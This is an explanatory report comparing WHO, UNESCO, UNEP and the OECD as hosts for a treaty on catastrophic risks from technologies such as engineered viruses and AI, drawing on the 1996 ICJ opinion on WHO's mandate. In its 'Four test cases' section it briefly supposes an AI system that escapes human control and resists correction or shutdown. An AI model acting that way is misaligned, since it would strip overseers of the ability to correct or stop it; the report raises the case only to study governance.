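# Which UN and international bodies could host a treaty on catastrophic risks from emerging technologies

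## What hosting a treaty involves, and the four bodies considered

Governments usually make global treaties with the help of an international organisation, which calls the meetings, supplies the staff and often runs the treaty once it exists. An organisation that does any of this is a host. No treaty covers catastrophic risks from new technologies as a group, and governments that wanted one would have to decide where to negotiate it and who should run it. Four existing bodies are obvious candidates: the World Health Organization (WHO); UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture; the UN Environment Programme (UNEP); and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Wilson and Baum (2013), who both worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, compared all four in *How to Create an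 International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* and recommended none outright.

### The risks in question

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale. To indicate how much harm counts as serious, Wilson's *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* cites Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited a 2008 book on such risks. They hold that an event that killed 10 million people would qualify, but one that killed 10,000 would not. The book's web page, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives corresponding damage figures of $10 trillion and $10 billion, and adds that a catastrophe can count as global even if some region escapes it.

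The two death tolls differ by a factor of a thousand, and the editors saw no need to set a threshold between them. This is probably not a serious problem for a treaty. Nobody knows a death toll in advance, so negotiators would have to define what they were regulating by activity, such as a type of experiment or computer system. Existential risk is a narrower idea, and the case for a treaty does not depend on it. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) reserves the term for threats of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects.

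An emerging technology is one that is still developing fast and whose worst effects are uncertain. The two that matter most here are bioengineering, the deliberate redesign of living organisms, and artificial intelligence. Nanotechnology (materials and machines between 1 and 100 nanometres in size) and geoengineering (altering the environment on a large scale to counter climate change) are also examples. Wilson judged that only bioengineering posed an immediate catastrophic risk, citing the bird flu virus that scientists modified in 2011 to spread easily among ferrets. He considered AI a future danger, but he was writing a decade before chatbots built on large language models reached the public.

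National laws have limited power over such technologies because people can develop them almost anywhere. Wilson (2012), in *Emerging Technologies*, gives the example of the physicist Richard Seed, who threatened to clone a human being in Mexico or Japan if the United States outlawed human cloning. Wilson proposed a single global treaty covering all the technologies, but separate treaties are also possible and might suit different hosts.

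### Treaties and soft law

The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* sets four conditions for a treaty. The parties must intend to create legal rights and duties, and they must be states or international organisations with the power to make treaties. The agreement must be in writing and governed by international law. Its title does not determine whether it is a treaty, and treaties may be called "convention", "agreement", "protocol" or "charter".

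Soft law consists of recommendations, principles and guidelines that states endorse without taking on legal duties. States often choose the word "declaration" to signal this, as they did with the Rio Declaration of 1992, but the 1984 Joint Declaration by Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. Soft law can also become binding over time. Parts of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which states did not originally intend as binding, have gained force as customary law, the unwritten rules that states come to accept as obligatory through long practice.

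States often compromise between a vague treaty and a detailed one by first concluding a framework convention, which sets general aims and creates institutions, and later adding protocols with specific duties. They protected the ozone layer this way, with the Vienna Convention of 1985 and then the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which deals with the substances that destroy ozone. This approach is attractive for a fast-moving technology because governments can agree on the institutions before they agree on the rules. A few organisations, including WHO, can also adopt opt-out regulations, which bind every member state except those that reject them in time.

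The distinction between binding and soft law matters when choosing a host, because an organisation may be active and respected in a field yet have produced almost no binding law there.

### How a treaty comes into being

Two recent treaties show the steps. The Minamata Convention limits the use and release of mercury, and the high seas treaty, formally the BBNJ Agreement, protects marine life in waters that belong to no country.

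First, an official body has to decide to begin negotiations. For mercury, UNEP's Governing Council, which then ran the organisation, did so in February 2009, after preparatory meetings in Bangkok and Nairobi. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), the council also asked UNEP's head to convene a negotiating committee from 2010, with the aim of finishing by 2013. For the high seas, the UN General Assembly, in which every UN member state has a seat, made the decision in June 2015. By then, a working group had held nine sessions over nine years, according to the United Nations' history of the talks. The host matters a great deal at this point because an organisation can start negotiations only on subjects within its mandate (the subjects and tasks its founding document gives it), and only if enough of its members want to.

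Government delegates then draft the text. According to the Minamata Convention's chronology, the mercury committee met five times between June 2010 and January 2013, with UNEP's chemicals branch as its secretariat, and finished by its deadline. The high seas talks took longer, with four sessions of a preparatory committee in 2016 and 2017, then five substantive sessions of a conference between 2018 and 2023. At this stage, the host mostly provides practical support. It supplies staff who know the subject, prepares the papers and keeps the delegates to a timetable.

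Adoption fixes the final text. When governments negotiate inside an organisation, one of its organs usually adopts the treaty by resolution. According to the United Nations guide, the membership of that organ should roughly match the states expected to join, so a body with few members is poorly suited to adopting a global treaty. Governments can instead call a separate conference, which by default adopts the text by a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting. UNEP hosted the talks on the mercury treaty, but a separate diplomatic conference in Kumamoto, Japan, adopted it in October 2013. The high seas conference adopted its text by consensus on 19 June 2023.

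Adopting a treaty does not bind any state to it. States next sign the treaty, which in most cases only announces that they intend to join. However, the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) notes that a signatory must meanwhile refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state consents to the treaty's obligations when it ratifies, usually after domestic approval and any necessary legislation. There is generally no deadline for ratification, and some signatories never ratify. In mid-November 2026, the high seas treaty had 145 signatories but only 105 parties.

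A state ratifies a treaty by lodging a formal document with the depositary, the official or government that keeps the treaty's records. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 550 treaties and must act impartially, so the role carries little power. As a general policy, the Secretary-General accepts worldwide treaties only if the General Assembly or a conference called by a UN organ produced them. The negotiators of a treaty drawn up at the OECD would therefore have to ask for an exception or find another depositary.

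A treaty enters into force when it starts to bind the states that have ratified it, and its text normally sets the condition for this. The mercury treaty needed 50 ratifications, reached that number in May 2017 and took effect ninety days later. *In a Triumph for Multilateralism, Governments Adopt High Seas Treaty* (IISD, 2023) reported that the high seas treaty needed 60. It entered into force on 17 January 2026, according to *China's Xiamen joins the bid to host High Seas Treaty secretariat* (Global Times, 2026). Some treaties require particular states to ratify. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty requires ratification by every country listed in one of its annexes, and it has still not entered into force. If an AI treaty required ratification by every leading AI power, any one of them could delay it in the same way.

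The mercury treaty took eight and a half years from the decision to negotiate to entry into force, and the high seas treaty took more than ten. States can apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force if its text allows this, but no host can make them ratify it.

### Running the treaty afterwards

Once a treaty is in force, its parties meet regularly to review it and take decisions. The parties to the mercury treaty first met in September 2017, met yearly for the first three years and have met every two years since. The High Seas Alliance's *CBD COP-17 Briefings* (2026) puts the first meeting under the high seas treaty in January 2027. Between meetings, the treaty's permanent staff, called the secretariat, continue the work. The Ramsar Convention's *The Secretariat* describes fairly typical duties. The staff of this wetland protection treaty organise meetings, publish decisions,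 maintain the official list of protected sites and help to recruit new parties.

The host organisation does not fully control such a secretariat. According to a legal paper prepared for the tenth meeting of the Ramsar Convention's parties, the host instructs the secretariat on administration, and the meeting of the parties instructs it on substance. The UN Secretary-General has confirmed the same division for the climate treaty's secretariat. So WHO, for instance, would not direct a treaty just because it hosted the secretariat.

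The wetlands treaty also shows how far governments can split the work between organisations. UNESCO is its depositary, yet *What is Ramsar* stresses that the treaty is not part of the UN or UNESCO system and answers only to its own parties. Its secretariat sits in Switzerland at the headquarters of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and private groups. This arrangement has disadvantaged the secretariat, which complained in a note to the treaty's standing committee that it had no recognition of its own, whereas the secretariats of the biodiversity and wildlife trade treaties had an "unchallenged status" because they came under UNEP.

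Governments behave as if the location of a secretariat matters. Belgium and Chile merged their rival bids for the high seas secretariat on 6 November 2026, leaving their two-city plan to compete with the Chinese city of Xiamen. *One Secretariat, Two Continents* (Vito De Lucia and Jianping Guo, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) cites research suggesting that headquarters affect who works for a secretariat and how states deal with it, and that a host can gain early, informal influence over the agenda. This research is about host countries. It seems reasonable to expect similar effects from host organisations, whose staff bring their own habits and contacts, but the evidence is less direct.

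### The four bodies

UNESCO dates from 1945, when governments adopted its constitution in London. Its purpose is to contribute to peace by promoting cooperation in education, science and culture. It is a specialised agency, which means an autonomous organisation with its own founding treaty and members, linked to the UN by agreement.

WHO is also a specialised agency. Its constitution dates from 1946 and took effect in April 1948. The agency's stated objective is the highest possible level of health for all peoples.

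UNEP, by contrast, is a subsidiary body of the UN General Assembly and has no founding treaty. The Assembly created it by resolution in December 1972, after a conference in Stockholm on the environment, to coordinate the UN's environmental work and keep the state of the environment under review.

The OECD is not part of the UN. Its founding convention was signed in Paris in December 1960 and took effect in September 1961, turning an older body set up to help Europe recover after the Second World War into a wider economic organisation. Its members use it to compare policies and agree common standards on matters such as growth, trade and taxation.

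### The verdicts of 2013

Wilson and Baum called WHO a "plausible but unlikely candidate". They thought UNESCO an excellent place to discuss the effects of emerging technologies but unlikely to draft a treaty on them. They considered the OECD "a reasonable fallback" if a more global organisation proved implausible. They considered UNEP the most experienced of the four, both in starting treaties and in the technologies themselves, but its mandate seemed too narrow for engineered viruses or AI. They did not rank the four bodies or list their criteria, but their reasons fall under five headings.

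| Criterion | WHO | UNESCO | OECD | UNEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Public health; AI and geoengineering fall outside | Social and human sciences; no gap noted | Economic and social welfare; no gap noted | Environment; engineered viruses and AI seem to fall outside |
| Membership | Not discussed | Not discussed | 34 developed countries, against 193 in the UN | Not discussed |
| Treaty record | One treaty, on tobacco | Many, mostly uncontentious; usually prefers soft law | Not discussed | Strong, with treaties on ozone and hazardous waste |
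| Money | Tight budget | Not discussed | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Work on the technologies | Genetic engineering, nanotechnology | Ethics, through a commission of 18 scholars | Nanotechnology, bioengineering | Biosafety, nanotechnology, geoengineering |

Gaps in Wilson and Baum's assessment weaken their comparison. They counted a tight budget against WHO without examining the other bodies' budgets, and they considered membership only where it was an obvious handicap. Since their assessment, the OECD has admitted more members, and WHO's member states adopted a second treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, in May 2025.

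They preferred a new international body to any of the four, calling it "perhaps the best option". It could begin by studying the benefits, risks and ethics of emerging technologies, involve the existing organisations, experts and campaign groups, and draft a treaty later. Their sixth consideration was access for non-governmental organisations, which they raised for the new body and for the UN's Economic and Social Council but did not apply to the four. More than 3,500 such groups had consultative status at the Council, but only a UN member state could propose treaty text there.

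One of their models for the new body was IUCN, which they credited with drafting CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, for adoption at the 1972 Stockholm conference. According to IUCN's own account, however, delegates from 80 countries agreed the text in Washington in 1973, after nearly three weeks and "much debate". An expert body can prepare a draft, but governments may still want to debate it at a conference of their own.

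Wilson and Baum acknowledged that any route would be hard. They described a general "treaty fatigue": some poorer countries lacked the staff to administer more treaties, and some richer ones disliked international law or did not want to pay for more of it. They hardly discussed what legal power each organisation has to turn an agreed text into an obligation, or whether it could detect a state breaking the rules, although a treaty on dangerous technology could fail on either point.

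## Mandate: what each body may deal with

An organisation's express powers are those set out in its founding document. It also has implied powers, which the document omits but which the organisation needs to do its work. A treaty on engineered viruses or AI would depend on implied powers or on broad readings of the express ones, because the governments that set up WHO, UNESCO, the OECD and UNEP between 1945 and 1972 were not thinking about either technology.

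The best guide to how broadly a body can read its mandate is a case that WHO lost in 1996 at the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court.

### WHO's question about nuclear weapons

In May 1993, the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, decided to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which is a non-binding legal opinion. The question, set out in the Court's *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996), was whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, "including the WHO Constitution", given the weapons' effects on health and the environment.

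The request divided the Assembly. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* (1996) recounts that Vanuatu, one of the four countries behind it, blamed nuclear activity in the Pacific for cancers, miscarriages and birth defects among its people. Britain, the United States, France and Russia, all nuclear powers, objected that WHO was the wrong place for the subject. WHO's legal counsel advised that the Assembly could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, and even with whether using them would violate WHO's constitution, but not with whether their use was lawful in general. The members then voted by secret ballot, 73 to 40 with 10 abstentions, to go ahead with the request.

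On 8 July 1996, the Court declined to answer, by 11 votes to 3. Weeramantry pointed out that the Court had never before refused an advisory opinion to a UN organ or agency entitled to request one. In the same year, the Court answered a broader question about nuclear weapons from the UN General Assembly, so the obstacle was the organisation asking, not the subject.

### Why the Court refused

Under the UN Charter, a specialised agency can ask the Court for an opinion if it has the General Assembly's permission, the question is a legal one, and the question arises "within the scope of" the agency's activities. WHO had permission, and the judges accepted that its question was legal even though it also had a political side. They still had to decide whether the question arose within the scope of WHO's activities.

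The judges interpreted WHO's constitution as they would any treaty, by the ordinary meaning of its words, their context and the treaty's purpose. They added that an organisation's own practice can also help to interpret its constitution. They found that WHO may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons "or of any other hazardous activity", and may take preventive measures to protect people if someone uses the weapons or engages in the activity. People who cite the case as a defeat for WHO tend to overlook this generous reading of its mandate.

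However, WHO had asked whether using the weapons was legal. The judges reasoned that an attack would have the same effects on health, and require the same measures from WHO, whether or not it was lawful. They therefore concluded that legality had no bearing on WHO's functions.

WHO's members had tried to answer this point by appealing to prevention. A 1987 expert report for WHO had concluded that no health service could cope with a nuclear war and that the only remedy was to prevent one. If so, a health agency had good reason to ask whether the law already forbade nuclear war. The Court replied that WHO could take only preventive steps within its listed functions. It also noted that the experts had declined to outline the political steps needed, and had suggested that WHO spread information and promote cooperation on health.

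The judges next considered implied powers. States can act on any subject, but under the principle of speciality international organisations have only the powers that their member states gave them for their common purposes. The Court accepted that these include unwritten powers, but applied a demanding test from its 1949 opinion on the UN's right to claim compensation for injuries to its staff. The power must follow "by necessary implication" from the organisation's duties, which means it must be essential to performing them and not just useful. WHO could do its work without ruling on the legality of nuclear weapons, so the Court found that it had no implied power to do so.

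The last main step in the Court's reasoning drew on the design of the UN system. The Charter gives the UN general powers and links it to independent agencies, each with its own sector. WHO's sector is public health, and the Court held that WHO could not encroach on the responsibilities of other parts of the system. The Court had "no doubt" that the use of force, the regulation of armaments and disarmament belonged to the UN and lay outside the competence of the specialised agencies. Otherwise, an agency could claim a say over whether states could lawfully use a weapon just by showing that the weapon could affect its objectives.

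The Court rejected two other arguments for WHO. WHO's Assembly had followed its procedures correctly, but the Court held that a proper vote cannot give an organisation a power it lacks. The General Assembly had welcomed WHO's request in a resolution, but the judges took this as political support, not as a ruling on WHO's competence.

### The dissents

Judges Mohamed Shahabuddeen, Christopher Weeramantry and Abdul Koroma voted against. Shahabuddeen (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*, argued that his colleagues had misread the question, and that WHO was asking only whether a member that used nuclear weapons would breach its duties under WHO's constitution. An organisation has a practical reason to ask this, because a member's breach can obstruct the organisation's work, and it may then want to take remedial measures.

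He also argued that, by holding that WHO had no competence over the legality of nuclear weapons, the majority implied that WHO's constitution contains no duty not to use them. If so, the Court had in effect answered WHO's question with a "no" while claiming that it could not answer. His argument fits the advice of WHO's legal counsel, who had told the Assembly that it could consider a possible violation of its own constitution. The majority replied briefly that the question was essentially about legality in general, and that WHO could not ask the Court to interpret its constitution on matters outside its functions. Weeramantry objected that the Court was already interpreting the constitution when it placed a matter outside WHO's functions.

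His wider disagreement matters more for choosing a host. He accepted the principle of speciality but denied that it rules out overlap between organizations. For example, WHO and the International Civil Aviation Organization could both have an interest in aircraft ventilation, and WHO shares an interest in nuclear waste with the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also considered prevention a central part of medicine, and thought it wrong to confine a health agency to providing care after a disaster. WHO's Assembly had passed resolutions in 1969 and 1970 urging a ban on chemical and biological weapons, and he found no sign that any state had objected that WHO was exceeding its mandate.

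The majority dismissed the 1969 resolution and others as containing only isolated passages. They were probably right about weapons, because Weeramantry's examples of overlap all concern civilian matters in which each agency has its own technical interest. None involves an agency judging whether a weapon is legal. His examples are persuasive for civilian technologies, though, and the majority's reasoning does not require that only one organisation deal with each subject.

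Judge Raymond Ranjeva was in the majority, but according to the International Court of Justice's summary of the individual opinions, he thought that the Court did have jurisdiction to advise WHO and that the Assembly had framed its question badly. Judge Shigeru Oda, by contrast, wanted the Court to discourage agencies from sending it general questions that did not arise from a real dispute.

### What the opinion leaves open

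The Court was deciding whether it could answer a question, not what treaties WHO could propose. The difference matters because WHO's constitution expressly allows it to "propose conventions, agreements and regulations" on international health matters. The judges considered this power and found it too remote from the question before them, but they did not say how far it extends.

The opinion probably means that WHO may not judge the legality of weapons but may help to make new law on health. Reading it as barring WHO from anything to do with legality goes too far, because every treaty changes what is lawful. WHO could not have adopted its tobacco treaty in 2003 if it had to leave the legality of harmful activities to others. The Court also saw nothing surprising in WHO's concern with developing international law, and mentioned its part in drafting a code of practice on moving radioactive waste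 across borders.

The opinion also does not settle what would happen if an organisation exceeded its mandate in preparing a treaty. States that ratified the treaty would probably remain bound even if the host lacked the mandate to call the talks. A court would not necessarily examine whether the host had that mandate. The judges repeated an earlier statement that each organ must determine its own jurisdiction "in the first place at least", and they reviewed WHO's decision because WHO had brought the question to them. WHO's constitution allows states to take disputes about its meaning further, but a government that disliked a treaty might find it simpler not to join.

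Long before any legal ruling, a doubtful mandate could give unwilling governments a respectable reason to oppose opening negotiations, as the nuclear powers did in 1993.

### The founding texts

Article 2 of WHO's constitution lists 22 functions that serve the agency's health objective. Besides proposing treaties, these include coordinating international health work, giving emergency aid when governments ask for it or accept it, and promoting research. The last function is a broad power to take "all necessary action" to attain WHO's objective, but the Assembly relied on it in the nuclear weapons case and lost.

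Article I of UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), which states the organisation's purpose, mentions only two kinds of treaty, and neither is about technological danger. UNESCO can recommend agreements that help ideas to flow freely, and conventions to protect books, works of art and "monuments of history and science". However, Article IV lets the General Conference adopt conventions and does not list the subjects they may cover, so a treaty on the safe conduct of science would have at least a reasonable basis.

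The difficulty for UNESCO lies more in the spirit of its constitution. In the preamble, the founders declared their belief in the "unrestricted pursuit of objective truth" and the free exchange of knowledge. A treaty on engineered pathogens might have to limit which experiments scientists perform, or how much they publish about making a virus more contagious. UNESCO could host such a treaty, but opponents could cite the preamble against it. Article I also forbids UNESCO to intervene in essentially domestic matters, but this is a weaker objection because a state that joins a treaty has chosen to accept its rules.

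The OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960) has a broader scope. Article 1 commits the organisation to policies for growth, employment, financial stability and trade. Article 2 commits members to develop their scientific and technological resources, encourage research, and avoid developments that "might endanger their economies or those of other countries". Article 3 commits them to share information, carry out studies and, where appropriate, take coordinated action. Almost any global catastrophe would endanger economies, so a lawyer could connect most technological risks to this text. But its clause on technology promotes research, so a treaty that restrained research would have to rest on the clause about economic dangers, which appears alongside growth and financial stability.

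UNEP's mandate comes from UN General Assembly resolution 2997, *Institutional and financial arrangements for international environmental cooperation*, adopted in 1972 by 116 votes to none, with 10 abstentions. The resolution created a governing council, a secretariat and a fund. It asked the council to promote cooperation on the environment and to ensure that governments gave enough attention to emerging environmental problems of wide international significance. The reference to emerging problems supports including new technologies in UNEP's work, but only where the problems they cause are environmental.

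The 1996 opinion's statement that disarmament lies outside the specialised agencies' competence applies directly to UNESCO, which is a specialised agency like WHO. The Court's argument from the Charter does not apply to the OECD, which is outside the UN system. But the OECD has no general competence either, and would need to show a link to its economic aims. Its members also declared in the preamble to its convention that they would respect their obligations in other organisations.

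UNEP is part of the UN itself, whose mandate includes disarmament, so the General Assembly could in principle give UNEP work that touched on weapons. Unless the Assembly does so, UNEP must keep to the environment, and its staff would have no obvious reason to want such work.

### Four test cases

The table shows the strongest link between each body's mandate and four possible events. A link means only that the body could justify working on some part of the problem.

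| Event | WHO | UNESCO | OECD | UNEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory accident releases an engineered virus | Epidemics and their prevention | Ethics and training of scientists | Research policy; economic damage | Harm to wildlife and ecosystems |
| A government develops a virus as a weapon | Medical preparation and response | Ethics of science | Economic damage, a weak link | Environmental harm |
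| An AI system escapes human control | Harm to health; medical uses of AI | Ethics; scientific cooperation | Technology policy; danger to economies | Energy and materials used by computers |
| Someone sprays aerosols into the stratosphere | Effects on health | Ethics; climate and ocean science | Economic effects | The atmosphere itself |

The laboratory accident is the easiest case for WHO. An escaped virus that infects people is plainly a health matter, and Article 2 includes work against epidemic diseases. WHO's authority over rules that apply before an accident, such as compulsory safety standards or a ban on certain experiments, is somewhat open to argument, because the Court described WHO's preventive role as protecting people once a hazardous activity takes place. But laboratory containment fits that description, since the experiment is itself the hazardous activity. A treaty on laboratory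 safety would also not require WHO to assess anyone's military conduct. If the organism harmed crops or wild animals but not people, WHO's claim would be much weaker and UNEP's stronger.

If the same virus came from a secret weapons programme, WHO could plan for an outbreak, treat the victims and share medical information, but it could not rely on those functions to host a disarmament treaty. UNESCO would face the same barrier. Disarmament belongs with the UN's own disarmament machinery, and states already have a separate treaty against biological weapons. This division causes problems because an experiment can look the same whether its purpose is a vaccine or a weapon. If WHO hosted a treaty on risky experiments, an inspection clause aimed at uncovering weapons work would be open to the objection that succeeded in 1996. Negotiators could reduce this risk by writing duties that apply to every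 laboratory regardless of purpose, but governments might then demand exemptions for military sites.

An AI system that its operators could no longer correct or shut down would fit none of the mandates well. Such a system might kill people, but the Court rejected the idea that an agency gains authority over the legality of a weapon merely because the weapon could affect the agency's objectives. By analogy, WHO could regulate AI in hospitals but not AI in general. UNESCO has a more direct link through science, but its text suits the ethics of AI much better than technical rules for keeping a powerful system under control. The OECD has the best claim of the four, because it can treat AI as a matter of technology policy and an uncontrolled system could clearly endanger economies by disrupting banks or power grids. Economic damage is a slightly awkward basis for a treaty if the main worry is human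 survival, but that does not make the OECD's claim legally unsound.

Stratospheric aerosol release means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. This form of geoengineering is plainly an environmental matter, so UNEP could take it up within its mandate. The other three bodies could study particular effects, such as air pollution or lost harvests. Only military use would raise the disarmament problem again.

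None of the four bodies has a strong claim to deal with more than one or two of these events. A treaty covering all emerging technologies, as Wilson proposed in 2012, would therefore go beyond the mandate of each. This matters mainly for the body that negotiates or adopts the treaty. A body that only stores the treaty's documents or houses its staff needs a much weaker link to the subject. UNESCO, for example, is the depositary of the wetlands treaty.

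### How far mandates stretch in practice

A sceptic could reply that founding texts matter less than this suggests, since organisations routinely work on subjects their founders never mentioned. UNESCO's constitution, for example, contains nothing specific about the ethics of technology, yet UNESCO set up the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST) in 1998. The commission has since advised on robotics, AI and, in 2023, climate engineering. UNESCO's member states also adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021.

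The OECD has moved in a similar direction, under a founding convention that devotes a single clause to science and technology. An early sign is its *Convention Establishing International Institute for Management of Technology* (1971). The organisation published safety guidance on genetic engineering in 1986, and its members endorsed principles for AI in 2019.

An organisation's years of unopposed work on a subject can strengthen the claim that the subject falls within its mandate. When judges interpret a treaty, they take account of later practice that shows agreement among the parties, and the Court applied this rule to WHO.

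But practice has to show that members agree the organisation has the particular power it claims. WHO had worked on nuclear weapons for decades, and its Assembly had received detailed reports on the medical consequences of nuclear war. The Court treated this as practice on health effects and gave it no weight on the question of legality. It also refused to count the 1993 resolution, because some members had opposed it. The same reasoning seems to apply to COMEST's record, which is good evidence that UNESCO may study and advise on new technologies, but much weaker evidence that it may adopt binding safety rules. The recommendation on AI ethics is stronger evidence because governments adopted it themselves, but it is not legally binding.

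Mandates seldom prevent international bodies from producing studies, advice and soft law, partly because such work demands little of governments and gives them no strong reason to object. A treaty that restricted profitable or militarily useful technologies would give them a stronger reason. Governments that had tolerated years of reports might then search a body's founding texts for grounds to object.

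### Widening a mandate

Where interpretation and practice are not enough, governments can change the text. This is easiest for UNEP, because its mandate rests on a General Assembly resolution and the Assembly can extend it with another one, without ratification by national parliaments. The Assembly used a resolution in 2012 to open UNEP's governing body to all UN members. The procedure for extending UNEP's work to engineered viruses or AI would be just as simple, but WHO and other organisations would probably resist.

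WHO's constitution is much harder to change. Two thirds of the Health Assembly must approve an amendment, and two thirds of the member states must then accept it through their national procedures. The World Health Organization's *Constitution* lists four amendments that entered into force between 1977 and 2005. The quickest took almost four years from adoption by the Assembly. The other three each took more than seven, although they only enlarged WHO's executive board. An amendment giving WHO authority over AI would be far more controversial, and could easily take longer than negotiating the treaty.

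Most amendments to UNESCO's constitution take effect once two thirds of the General Conference approve them. Those that involve "fundamental alterations in the aims of the Organization", or that create new obligations for members, also need acceptance by two thirds of all member states. This extra step can block an amendment. In 1995, the General Conference agreed to change the rules on leaving the organisation, mainly by requiring 24 months' notice, but the amendment had still not entered into force when UNESCO published its 2022 edition of the constitution. Supporters of a new mandate for technological safety would try to avoid the extra step by arguing that the mandate merely spelled out UNESCO's existing work on science. Opponents would call it a new aim. If they could not agree, UNESCO's constitution provides for the International Court of Justice or an arbitral tribunal to settle the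 dispute.

The OECD's convention has no amendment clause. Under the general law of treaties, its members could amend it by agreement, but an amendment would bind only those that accepted it. An organisation could hardly function with different aims for different members, so in practice nearly all of them, and probably every one, would have to consent. The OECD's text is therefore formally the most rigid of the four. This rigidity may not matter much, because the existing wording is broad enough for most civilian technologies, and the OECD's governing council can set up new subsidiary bodies without amending the convention.

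Governments can also avoid amendment by writing the host's new tasks into the treaty they are negotiating. WHO's constitution allows the organisation to perform duties that a convention assigns to it if they are consistent with its objective. A treaty on laboratory safety could easily meet that condition, but a treaty on AI could do so only for the parts that concerned health. UNESCO's constitution partly addresses this kind of limit by permitting joint committees with other organisations. Two agencies could in theory divide a treaty according to their mandates, though they would then need to agree on who was responsible for any danger that neither mandate clearly covered.

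## Membership: which states take part in each body

A host's membership determines which states can vote to open treaty talks and which can attend them by right. It also determines which states vote on the final text if one of the host's organs adopts it. WHO, UNESCO and UNEP are open to nearly every country, while the OECD admits members by invitation. Since Wilson and Baum compared these four bodies in 2013, the United States has moved to leave WHO and UNESCO, and a few other governments have also announced departures.

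### Current numbers

The number of WHO members is disputed. WHO's *Countries* lists 194, including the United States. KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026), a briefing from an American health policy research group, gives 193 because it treats the United States as having left. Accepting Argentina's disputed departure as well would reduce the count to 192. UNESCO had 194 members in July 2025, according to Michigan Public (2025), and the two departures announced that year take effect only on 31 December 2026.

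| Body | Members | Date and source | United States | China | Russia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | 194, or 193 without the United States | Current list, WHO; March 2026, KFF | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UNESCO | 194 | July 2025, Michigan Public | Until 31 December 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UNEP | 193, every UN member | Since the General Assembly's resolution of December 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
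| OECD | 38 | 2025, OECD membership list | Yes | No | No | No |

WHO and UNESCO can have more members than the UN because they also admit some countries outside it. The Cook Islands and Niue belong to both agencies, and Palestine belongs to UNESCO. A UN member can join WHO by accepting its constitution, while other applicants need a simple majority vote in the World Health Assembly.

Members do not always have a vote. When the World Health Assembly opened in May 2026, nine countries, including Afghanistan, Sudan and Venezuela, had already lost theirs over unpaid dues, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*.

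### UNEP's move to universal membership

For its first forty years, UNEP had a Governing Council of 58 states, which the UN General Assembly elected by region. Africa had 16 seats, Asia 13, the Western European and Others Group 13, Latin America 10 and Eastern Europe 6. Other governments could attend but not vote.

At the Rio summit on sustainable development in June 2012, governments called for a council with universal membership. The General Assembly agreed that December, and in March 2013 it renamed the council the UN Environment Assembly. The council first met under that name in Nairobi in June 2014. Wilson and Baum did not mention the change, possibly because they published their comparison in February 2013, in the same week that the council held its first session open to all UN members as full participants.

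The UNEP Governing Council, which launched the mercury negotiations in 2009, had 58 voting members. Its successor, the UN Environment Assembly, gives every UN member a vote, so no government could complain that others had started talks without it. But the assembly usually works by consensus, so universal membership also lets more states block a proposal. In 2019, Switzerland withdrew a proposal for the assembly to commission a study of geoengineering after the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed it. A proposal to negotiate binding rules would probably meet more resistance than one for a study.

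A state belongs to UNEP because it is a member of the UN, so it cannot leave one and stay in the other. It can still stop attending UNEP's meetings or paying contributions.

### How the OECD admits members

The OECD's founding convention lets its governing council invite any government prepared to accept the obligations of membership. The council must decide unanimously, so a single member can block a candidate.

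Joining the OECD is a slow process. Its council opens accession talks and adopts a roadmap for the candidate. Specialist committees then compare the country's laws and practices with OECD standards in fields such as tax, corruption and the environment, and often ask for reforms. After the committees give their opinions, the council votes on whether to invite the candidate, and an invited candidate then completes its domestic procedures. Colombia took about seven years, from 2013 to 2020, and Costa Rica about six, from 2015 to 2021. These two countries, along with Latvia and Lithuania, raised the membership from the 34 that Wilson and Baum counted to 38.

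Eight countries were in talks to join the OECD in 2025. Its council had opened talks with Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru and Romania in January 2022, and with Indonesia and Thailand in 2024. If all eight joined, the OECD would have 46 members but would still lack China, India and Russia. Russia began accession talks in 2007, but the OECD suspended them in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, and ended them in February 2022, after the full invasion of Ukraine. China and India are "key partners", which take part in some of the OECD's work without a vote on its council. Wilson and Baum hoped that the OECD's Global Forums, which include non-members, would partly make up for these gaps in membership. Non-members can speak at the forums but have no say in what the OECD adopts.

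### The United States and WHO

On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO. Two days later, his government notified the UN Secretary-General, the depositary of WHO's constitution. WHO (2025) told its Assembly that the notice gave 22 January 2026 as the departure date. On that day, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the State Department announced that the withdrawal was complete (HHS, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026).

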